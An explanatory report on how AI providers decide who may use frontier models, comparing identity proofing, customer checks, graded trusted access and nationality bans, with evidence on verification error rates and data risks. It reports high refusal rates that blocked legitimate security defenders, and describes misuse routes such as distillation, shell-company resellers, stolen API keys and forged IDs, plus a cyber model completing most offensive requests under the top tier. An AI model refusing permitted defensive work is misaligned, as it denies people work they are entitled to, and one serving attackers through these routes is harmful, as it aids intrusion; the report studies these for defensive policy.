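# Identity Checks and Nationality Restrictions as Security Measures for AI Model Access

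## The problem of deciding who may use a model

Access control for AI models means deciding who may use a model and on what conditions. It matters most for the strongest general-purpose systems, which can write software, help with laboratory science and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The companies that run these models set their own terms of use. Governments have begun to set terms too, arguing that some uses threaten national security.

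The two competing approaches are to check who each user is, whom they work for, what they want the model for and whether their record raises concern, or to exclude people by citizenship, or companies by country, without looking further into the individual case. Much of the public evidence on misuse comes from detailed accounts published by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. These accounts call for some caution because Anthropic sells access to its models, competes with several of the companies it accuses and describes activity that outsiders cannot inspect.

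### How people reach a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the servers of its provider or of a cloud company. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. How much the provider learns about users depends on how they access the model.

A private user typically opens a consumer account, adds a payment card for a paid plan and types into a website or app. Software developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. A secret code, the API key, identifies the account to charge but not the person using the model. A developer who builds an app on the model may have thousands of users whose requests all arrive under one key. Thieves can also use a key. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used a victim's stolen key for roughly three weeks.

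Organisations can also buy access through a cloud platform. Anthropic's *Feature availability*, a documentation page for its programming tool Claude Code, lists four such routes, which divide the work between the companies differently. Google operates the service on its own cloud. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs the service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Amazon offers two versions. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud division AWS processes the customer's data, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. On the Claude Platform on AWS, customers sign in and pay through Amazon but send their requests to Anthropic's own API. On all four routes, Claude Code sends Anthropic no error reports or usage statistics by default. A rule about who may use Claude therefore has to work on several routes, some of which another company controls.

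A reseller sells access to a provider's model through accounts the reseller controls, with or without the provider's permission. The provider sees the reseller's account but may know nothing about the buyers. One account that Anthropic investigated in 2026 belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

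### Why a provider can cut a user off

Providers decide who may use a model partly through contracts. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company may suspend anyone's access at any time without notice. Users agree not to share their logins, resell the service or use it to train competing models, and they must follow the company's policy on supported countries and regions.

The provider can enforce the contract because every request has to reach a server that it or its cloud partner runs. It can refuse a single request, close an account or switch off a model altogether. If it has kept records, it can also review months of activity and find patterns that no single request would reveal.

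This power lasts only while the provider alone holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the provider. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that when a foreign customer uses a model hosted in the United States, the weights stay there and only access to the capability crosses the border. The provider can withdraw that access. Once a developer publishes the weights, copies spread across the world and, as Reddie notes, nobody can practically contain them. Anyone with a copy, including someone who stole the weights, can retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests, and the provider cannot cut them off by closing an account.

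The law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may avoid its monitoring by using open-source models or another provider. How well refusing someone access prevents misuse depends partly on how good those alternatives are.

### Four threats

Access controls have to deal with at least four kinds of wrongdoer, and a measure that stops one may do nothing about another.

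**The attacker** wants help with a cyber or biological attack. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 for the danger the actor posed, the help the model could give and the likely impact. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, and they chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures do not describe all misuse. An actor's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), so a user's lack of expertise is poor evidence that the user is harmless.

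Biology poses a harder problem, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could serve either purpose. All of them were working scientists, and the company does not assert that any intended harm. In one case, a reseller's customer took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and Anthropic's classifiers, which are automatic filters for dangerous content, allowed the work. The company concluded that filters cannot reliably determine intent in highly technical fields, and that safe access to such help requires "account and institutional signals", meaning information about the user and the user's employer. That conclusion supports checks on users in general, but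 it does not establish which facts about a user predict harm.

A spy for a foreign intelligence service can use a model through an ordinary account. Anthropic reported banning a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets it judged consistent with Russian state espionage. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies, concentrated in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Filters have some chance of catching such work because requests for help breaking into computers are recognisable. The same report describes a China-based user who gathered public information on microwave weapons and their suppliers and had Claude draft briefings for senior party, military or security officials. Filters have much less chance of catching this user, because a journalist or think-tank analyst might send very similar requests and differ in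 whom they work for.

**The distiller** is a rival company that trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can use the same technique to acquire capabilities for a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them. Any one of its requests may look harmless, because the damage comes from collecting answers in bulk. Anthropic argues that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that dangerous capabilities will spread further if the copier publishes the weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with two other agencies that, according to CyberScoop, accused Chinese companies of systematic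 extraction. To guard against distillation, it matters less who types the requests than which company receives the answers.

**The insider** is a lab employee who leaks weights or secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding stole thousands of pages of confidential information about AI technology for the benefit of China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies Ding as a Chinese national whom Google hired in 2019 and the material as documents on AI chips, so the case concerned secrets, not weights. Checks on customers can't prevent a theft like this, and confirming Ding's identity wouldn't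 have prevented it either, since Google knew whom it had hired. A bar on Chinese nationals would have kept Ding out, but it would also have excluded every Chinese engineer who stole nothing.

### Identifying, vetting and excluding by nationality

Identity proofing means establishing that a person is who they claim to be, usually by comparing a government document with a live photograph. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes one procedure. The user presents a passport, driving licence or national identity card to Persona, an outside verification company, and may have to take a live selfie. The document must be the physical original, not a photocopy, screenshot or digital ID. A successful match ties the account to a real, named person, but does not show what that person intends or who will read the model's answers.

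Know-your-customer (KYC) is a duty or practice, taken from banking, of identifying customers, finding out which people or companies ultimately own or control them (their beneficial owners), and monitoring how they use the service. Ownership matters because a registered company can still conceal its parent. Anthropic reports, for example, that the Chinese lab MiniMax sold access to US models through a shell company with no obvious link to itself. To verify an organisation, Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and registration number, plus an identity document from the person who applies. These details identify the customer, but full KYC would also identify the beneficial owner and monitor the customer's conduct after sign-up.

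Vetting means investigating a person's record, ties and conduct to judge whether they can be trusted with access. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application on altering a virus. The application suggested that civilian researchers would do the work at a military research institute. That affiliation, which a passport would not have revealed, was part of the reason the company investigated further. Providers can pair vetting with trusted access, a scheme in which approved users get fewer refusals or more capable models than the public. Guru and colleagues describe one such scheme, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets people who defend computer systems continue with work that an attacker might also request. Employers also use vetting, which is the type of check most directly relevant to insiders.

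A nationality-based restriction admits or excludes people by citizenship, wherever they are. It differs from a rule based on location or corporate ownership. Anthropic, for instance, does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but that policy does not depend on an individual's citizenship. A nationality rule is easy to write but awkward to apply, because an email address and a payment card do not establish citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to determine users' nationality. In practice, such a rule relies on identity proofing, with access decided by the nationality shown on the passport.

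Suppose two people apply to use a model that is good at finding security flaws. One is an officer of a hostile intelligence service, who passes the identity check because the passport is genuine and the name and face match it. The other is a Dutch engineer who protects the network of a hospital in an allied country. A rule that admits only US citizens would exclude the officer, unless the intelligence service had recruited an American to apply instead, but it would also exclude the engineer, who would do no harm. Of these measures, only vetting tries to assess what the applicants would do with the model. It may still reach the wrong answer, and it takes up both applicants' time and intrudes on their privacy.

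In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, which Bloomberg Government also reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

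Most of the people whom access rules exclude or inspect are not the people the rules are meant to stop. Anthropic said its recalled commercial model had hundreds of millions of users. If a check wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 100 million harmless users, it would produce 100,000 false positives. A citizenship rule does not try to tell harmless foreigners from harmful ones, so it excludes them all. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that users in allied countries can lose a leading model overnight if Washington so wishes. It also asks who would set the grades in any system of graded access, what published criteria they would use, and what recourse people denied access would have. Any comparison of identity checks and nationality restrictions has to count the harmless people each one affects, as well as the attackers, spies, distillers and insiders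 it stops or fails to stop.

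## Identity checks and what they prove

A provider has to know who an applicant is before it can check their record or reject them for their citizenship, so vetting and nationality rules both start with identity proofing. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025), the current US standard, sets out the procedure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it for federal agencies and for organisations that provide or use identity proofing. AI companies are free to do less, but the standard provides a scale for judging their checks.

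### From document to account

The check begins when the applicant photographs a passport or identity card. Software then reads the name, date of birth and a government-issued number, such as the passport number. These details have to identify one person, because many users may share a name.

Software then tests whether the document is genuine. It checks the layout, looks for security features such as holograms and for signs of tampering, and compares the printed text with the barcode or the coded lines at the foot of a passport page. It should also confirm that the camera is viewing a physical card, not a picture on a screen. A well-made forgery can pass all these tests, so NIST adds a comparison with outside records. For an American driving licence, the checker can ask a service with access to the state's motor vehicle records whether the name, birth date and number are correct. Applicants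 do not see this comparison, and a company that skips it has not confirmed that the details on the card match any outside record.

The face match checks whether the person presenting the document is its rightful owner. Software scores how closely a selfie resembles the portrait on the document and accepts the pair if the score meets a cut-off. Raising the cut-off keeps out more impostors but also rejects more rightful owners, whose portraits may be years old.

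A liveness test guards against someone who holds a printed photo, a mask or a screen up to the camera. In an active test the user has to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive test only analyses the image. Attackers can also avoid the camera by feeding a forged video into the connection between the phone and the server, which NIST calls an injection attack. NIST considers every kind of remote proofing vulnerable to this in some way. It warns that liveness tests and live document capture make the attack harder but do not stop every version of it.

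The last step links the result to an account and to whatever the user will sign in with, such as a passkey. NIST also requires a notice to an address that the checker has validated, so that people can object if someone else has used their identity. After that, the provider normally sees only the sign-in and doesn't check the user's face again.

### Assurance levels

NIST defines three identity assurance levels (IALs) and grades documents as fair, strong or superior. It lists a physical driving licence as an example of a strong document. A passport is superior only if the checker verifies the digital signature stored in its chip. A photograph of the passport's main page counts as strong at most. The table summarises NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* and the threats that each level addresses.

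| Level | Evidence | Setting | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One document, fair or better | Online or in person | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, stolen personal details |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong document, two strong ones, or one superior | Online or in person | The above, plus basic forgery, stolen documents and targeted attacks |
| IAL3 | As for IAL2, plus a biometric sample that the checker keeps | In person or at a controlled kiosk, with a trained agent | The above, plus advanced forgery and deception |

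A check on one driving licence and a selfie can reach IAL1 if the checker also compares the details with a reliable source. An online check can reach IAL2 if the applicant adds another document or a phone reads the passport's chip, but it cannot reach IAL3. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for one physical document and sometimes a selfie, and their instructions to users mention neither a second identity document nor a chip scan. Judging by those instructions, their checks reach IAL1 at best.

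That level works better against cheap mass registration than against espionage. Even IAL3 can fail against states, because every test depends on the authority that issued the document. If a government gives its intelligence officer a real passport in a false name, the document is genuine, and both the officer's face and the official record match it.

### What AI companies ask for

Anthropic was already using an outside company, Persona, to verify users' identities two months before the June 2026 order against foreign access. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* compares two versions of Anthropic's help page side by side. The April version limits the checks to "a few use cases" without naming them. Users may see a verification prompt when they open certain capabilities or during what Anthropic calls routine integrity checks.

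*Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company changed its privacy policy in June to cover ID scans and selfies. *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (SC Media, 2026) reported that the policy, due to take effect on 8 July, also covers facial geometry templates, which are sets of measurements computed from the face. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the change applied only to a small group of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal. The help page describes a wider practice, in which a user can be prompted for an identity check just for opening a certain capability. By the end of August, Anthropic had added checks on businesses and no longer let users use a webcam instead of a phone camera.

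The checks may affect some nationalities more than others. In October, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) described Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who said they had lost their accounts after verifying their identity. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and there could be another, such as where the accounts were created. In April, the help page listed "account creation from an unsupported location" as a ground for a ban, so a user who had opened an account in such a country and later moved could lose it whatever passport they held. The company had removed that ground from the page by the end of August, which makes it harder for users to tell a location rule from a nationality rule.

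OpenAI started earlier, in April 2025, with a process called Verified Organization, which opened its more advanced models to customers who verified themselves (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). Under the current rules, set out in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may check the business, the individual or both, depending on the product. It may ask a business for a tax or registration number, official documents and a description of how it uses or plans to use the models, and may compare the answers with official registers. An individual needs an original document from a country on OpenAI's list and may verify only one account or organisation. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had.

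A failed identity check can be hard to reverse. OpenAI does not override results by hand or explain individual decisions, although some applicants may retry or appeal. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer described submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account under an English name. The system reported a mismatch and locked, so the developer could not try again with a passport in the English name. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company occasionally asks ordinary users for government ID and allows no exceptions.

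Neither company checks everyone, and users who object can go elsewhere. The research firm Forrester suggested in *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* that Anthropic's move might prompt Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to tighten access too. It also expected some users to switch to providers that don't ask for ID, or to run models on their own machines.

### How often the checks fail

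An identity check can reject an honest user or accept a dishonest one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. The best public evidence on honest users comes from a trial with the US General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the federal government. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people across the United States who tried five commercial systems on their own phones. Each person photographed an identity card and took a selfie for every system. The study counted a rejection at any stage, from a poor photograph to a failed liveness test.

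The most accurate system rejected 10.5% of genuine users. Three others rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. At 10.5%, a provider that checked a million genuine users would turn away about 105,000 at the first attempt. Retries should reduce that number. The participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to take a better photograph. Anthropic, by contrast, allows several attempts and says that most failures end with a retake or a different document.

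Two of the five systems treated all the groups in the study alike, within the margin of error. A third rejected Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones significantly more often than its average. A fourth rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than its average. NIST allows any demographic group's error rate to exceed the overall rate by no more than a quarter. An industry average would hide the differences between systems, so a company that buys one needs results for that particular product.

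The main evidence on how well identity checks catch dishonest users comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of tests by the US Department of Homeland Security. The department tested seven systems on genuine identity documents from Maryland and California and on fraudulent ones obtained through its investigators' laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven accepted too many fraudulent documents to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine ones. The system with the lowest rejection rate for genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of the fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fraudulent ones.

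An attacker who can try repeatedly has a better chance than these percentages suggest. If a system accepts 13.8% of forgeries and each attempt is independent, five attempts give a 52% chance that at least one succeeds. Even a document checker that complies with NIST's limits can accept one fraudulent document in ten and reject one genuine document in ten.

Selfie matching works better. The Department of Homeland Security tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals, but three failed more than half the time to recognise the rightful owner, as Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports. Impostors who resembled the owner in age, sex and similar traits fooled the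 median system 11 times as often as other impostors did. NIST permits one false match in 10,000 comparisons. A system at that limit with the same weakness would accept about one in 900 similar-looking impostors. Someone who borrows or buys a document can choose one belonging to a person who looks similar.

Liveness tests fall between the two. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for stopping fakes, letting through 1.7% of them. Three of six active systems met or beat that standard, and one of these stopped every fake but turned away about 6% of real people.

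The weakness in document checking matters more than the stronger results for faces, because a forger can pass both the face match and the liveness test by printing their own photograph on a false document. Those tests do protect against someone who presents another person's document. Comparing the document with government records would expose invented details, but it would miss a real person's details printed beside the forger's photograph unless the checker could also obtain the portrait that the government holds.

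These results are a limited guide to identity checks at AI companies. Both government tests used American documents, while Anthropic accepts identity cards from most countries. Both also gave the vendors code names, so outsiders cannot use them to look up Persona's error rates. Evidence on how often criminals use synthetic faces is weaker still. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma, 2026) cites a 700% rise in deepfake incidents at financial technology firms in 2023, and a projection by the consultancy Deloitte that AI-enabled fraud could cost Americans $40 billion in 2027. The first figure doesn't include the number of incidents before the rise, the second is a forecast of money lost, and neither measures the share of identity checks that involve a forged face.

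Mistakes also arise outside the software that these tests measured. OpenAI runs a trusted-access scheme for cybersecurity work, called Daybreak. In a support notice current in November 2026, OpenAI said that it had corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It called the fault its own error and apologised, but the users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of getting their access back. For a security researcher in the middle of a job, this had the same effect as a rejection. The notice doesn't include the number of accounts or the nature of the fault, so it is unclear whether the process had approved people who should have failed.

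### What a passed check leaves open

Even if every step of an identity check works perfectly, the provider learns only that a named person held a genuine document in front of a camera on a particular day. It does not learn the person's intent or employer. OpenAI asks customers about their business, but their answers are unverified unless someone investigates further.

The provider also does not know who uses the account after the check. A verified employee can leave a session open for a colleague, and a verified customer can hand over a password or sell the account. Hardware keys make it harder to steal a login remotely, but an owner can still choose to give the key away. Repeating the check at each sign-in would narrow this gap, but it would also expose honest users to the error rates above each time.

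Knowing a user's name still has some security value because it lets a provider link several accounts to one person, make a ban follow that person and give investigators somewhere to start. Forrester expects identity checks to make users' activity easier to track and to deter hackers to some extent. These benefits depend on attackers using their own identities, or at least on false ones being expensive to obtain.

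The check also does not reliably reveal citizenship, so a company could verify every user and still be unable to separate citizens from foreigners. NIST's list of core details for identity proofing contains a name, a date of birth, an address and a government number, but no nationality. Many countries issue driving licences to foreign residents, and OpenAI also accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which governments issue to non-citizens.

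A passport states one nationality but leaves out any second one, and a foreign passport alone does not show whether its holder is a permanent resident of the United States. To apply a nationality rule, a provider would have to ask many verified users for another document or check government records. When the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals in June, the company had been checking identities for two months, but only for some users, and those who had shown a driving licence had given no evidence of their citizenship.

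### Who holds the documents

Identity checks create a new store of passport and face images. For Claude, the contractor Persona collects and keeps these images, and Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and how long it keeps them. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona's system, for example during an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy the images or train models on them. Users of OpenAI's forum say that OpenAI also uses Persona. If they are right, one contractor handles identity documents for customers of both labs.

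Anthropic's help page does not give a retention period. In April and June, it said that Persona would delete the data within unspecified limits set by Anthropic, but that sentence was gone by the end of August. NIST would require a published deletion process and a published default retention period for facial data. Retention periods can be short. In the General Services Administration's trial, vendors had to delete everything within 24 hours. When the chat platform Discord briefly tested Persona, Persona could keep a user's information for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026).

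Anthropic says it will disclose identity data when a valid legal process requires it, so neither company can promise users that a court or government agency will never see their records. Disclosure has greater consequences here than when a shop or bank holds a copy of a passport, because the provider can connect the name to everything the person has asked the model. Forrester counts this activity tracking as a benefit to the company, but for a dissident or a lawyer it is the main reason to object to identity checks.

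Thieves may also get the records. In October 2025, Discord confirmed that hackers had stolen photographs of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than two million photographs. Discord blamed 5CA, its customer support contractor. According to the privacy company Proton, 5CA denied that it had handled government IDs for Discord and that its systems had been hacked. Discord said the breach affected only people who had dealt with its support or safety teams, so the risk came from having staff review difficult cases. An AI company that offers appeals also has to let someone look at users' documents. Refusing appeals would remove that risk but leave wrongly rejected users with no remedy.

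Some people cannot complete the check. Oommen and Sharma studied blind and low-vision Americans who had to prove their identity to government services, using 219 Reddit posts and interviews with 16 people. They found that taking a selfie, photographing a card and passing a liveness test often required help from someone else, who might then see the person's private details. The study does not measure how often this happens or cover AI companies, but those companies ask for the same photographs. Other people lack a current photo ID or a phone with a camera. NIST proposes using trained referees to consider unusual cases, and allowing someone to vouch for an applicant who is, for example, homeless. Anthropic offers a help form to users who run out of attempts, while OpenAI refuses to make exceptions.

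### Proving one fact at a time

Digital credentials could answer part of the privacy objection, because they can prove one fact without revealing the rest. In a common design, the issuer, such as a state motor vehicle department, scrambles each fact about the holder with a different random number and signs the list of scrambled values. To prove that they are over 18, the holder has their phone reveal only that entry and its random number. The checker repeats the scrambling, finds the result in the signed list and verifies the issuer's signature. It learns nothing from the hidden entries. Services that compare records may still recognise the same signed list, unless the phone uses a different list each time.

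Such a credential could include citizenship or permanent residence. A provider subject to a nationality rule could then request only that fact, leaving no passport image to store or steal. The applicant can unlock the credential on their own phone, for example with a PIN, and NIST accepts this at IAL2 without a selfie. This would help some of the people excluded by camera checks, though not those without a phone or an official identity.

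Governments have begun to issue digital identity credentials. NIST lists mobile driving licences from US states, a digital card for US permanent residents, the European Union's identity wallet and Japan's My Number card, and rates them all as superior evidence. By that measure, a mobile driving licence is stronger proof than a plastic one. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless accept plastic licences and refuse digital IDs, possibly because their checks rely on photographs and a picture of a phone screen is easy to fake. To benefit from a digital credential, a company has to verify the issuer's signature, which requires a connection to each issuing system it chooses to trust.

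This kind of privacy weakens security. A provider that learns only that a user is an adult or a citizen cannot check that user's record, and may not recognise them if they return after a ban. An issuer can reduce the second problem by giving each person a fixed pseudonym for each service. The provider can then recognise a returning user without knowing their name, but would still need the name to vet them.

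## Customer checks and graded access

To decide whether a user should have a model that can break into computers, a provider needs to know who the user works for, what the work is and who has agreed to it, as well as the user's name. It can find this out through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. AI companies have begun to combine these checks with graded access, which is trusted access in several tiers.

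### What a full customer check covers

Suppose a tester at a small security firm wants a model's help to break into a hospital's network so that the hospital can fix the weaknesses found. An identity check gives the provider the tester's name. A full customer check would also confirm that the firm exists and that the tester is authorized to act for it, and would identify the firm's beneficial owner. The provider would ask what the firm wants the model for, so that it could compare the answer with later use. It would also want proof that the hospital has agreed to the test, because the same commands would be a crime without the hospital's permission. After approval, it would monitor the account in case the firm had lied or somebody else took over the login.

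Some customer information is much easier to verify than the rest. A public register can confirm that a firm exists. Confirming who owns it takes more work, because a shell company also has genuine registration papers. A customer may not keep to its stated purpose, and a letter of permission helps only if the provider can confirm who signed it. Monitoring does not depend on the customer's honesty, but the provider sees only the requests and answers, and often cannot tell whose network is at the other end.

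### From banks to cloud companies

Banks developed these checks to catch money laundering. In 2018, for example, a US rule began requiring banks to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of a company opening an account, and one person who controlled it.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to check any customer who rents enough to train a leading model, keep records, and report high-risk customers. They argued that renting allows finer control than selling chips because the provider can limit a customer's computing use and cut off access at any time.

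In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) explains that cloud companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and determine whether any were using US data centres to train AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the department's export controls, said the duty would extend to the cloud companies' foreign resellers. Providers would also have to report any deal that could lead to a foreign person training a large model useful for cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, this reporting duty would apply if the provider knew of such a deal or was aware that one was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid it by choosing not to investigate.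 Because the draft covered only foreign customers, providers would first have had to determine which customers were foreign.

By March 2025, the proposed rule had not taken effect, and President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders it was based on. March 2025 is the date of the copy used for *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. It is unclear what has happened to the proposal since then.

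Commerce has meanwhile adopted a different rule, in force since 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from getting round chip controls by renting from data centres in third countries. To comply, data centre operators have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which is one part of KYC, but they do not have to ask what those customers intend.

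Both rules concern rented computing power. For people who send requests to a hosted model, the AI companies have written their own schemes.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

People who defend computer systems often have to do what attackers do, such as write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Many faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, now named Daybreak, in February 2026 to reduce such refusals for approved users. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what the models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

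Daybreak has two tiers above standard access. The table summarises OpenAI's current rules.

| Tier | Who may apply | Intended work | General-purpose models | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Secure software development, code review, patching | Standard safeguards | None |
| Blue | Adults applying for themselves, companies, governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking that patches work | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models; usually standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and later ones | None |
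| Red | Organisations only | Authorised attacks to test a system, research into new flaws | Fewer refusals, including on the newest models | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI then considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It gives no weights or pass marks for these factors, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Daybreak is off by default, so an administrator in an approved organisation still has to switch it on for particular staff or projects.

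Blue has become less valuable on newer models. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue users get the same safeguards as the public. When OpenAI launched Blue and Red in August, it described both tiers as open to approved individuals. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, although some may have it as an exception. An independent researcher who applies today therefore cannot get fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest general-purpose models.

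Individuals also need at least one hardware security key, a physical device used to sign in. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret cannot be copied to another device, and it checks the make of each key when the user registers it. A user who removes the key can lose approval and must then repeat the identity check and reapply, with no guarantee of being approved again. The rules are looser for organisations. In May, OpenAI let them simply declare that their staff's sign-in system resisted phishing.

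Approved customers may not sell or pass on their access, or build it into a product that outsiders use. Without this ban, one approved customer could serve hundreds of people whom OpenAI had never checked. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that security companies that want to serve their own customers have to go through a partner programme. Approved customers may test systems they do not own only with explicit permission.

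OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at first to a few approved Red customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of these flaws were new. Customers need approval for this specific model, and OpenAI accepts their requests only from network addresses on an agreed list. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests something high-risk. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training helps keep the model out of the wrong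 systems, but a dishonest user can set a scope that includes systems they have no permission to test.

Monitoring also has drawbacks for honest customers. In late October, OpenAI told Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some users feared that the company would train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, who leads safety at OpenAI, told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data to prevent misuse.

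### One request at three levels

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives an example of how the tiers differ. The request was for a complete program to bypass a password-protection feature on Apple computers and read data stored by a web browser. A security tester might need such a program to show a company what an intruder could take, but a thief could also use it to steal the data. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request both with standard safeguards and with Blue access. With Red access, GPT-5.6 Cyber complied, although its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Cyber, had refused at the same tier.

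OpenAI also measured how often its models completed a larger set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access. The test does not cover the routine defensive work for which OpenAI designed Blue, so Blue may help more than the half-point difference suggests. Whether a customer can get help with the most dangerous requests depends almost entirely on approval for Red. If OpenAI approves the wrong organisation, the model will refuse very little, and the company has to rely on monitoring to detect misuse.

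Blue's predecessor made a clear difference to less advanced work. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw. The standard model declined and offered safer help, but it wrote the demonstration for an approved defender. When asked to try the demonstration on a live server, the model refused even the approved defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber complied and broke into a test machine. The request included no evidence of who owned the server. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that wider access would require more confidence about which systems customers target and whether they have permission.

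### Anthropic's route from closed list to applications

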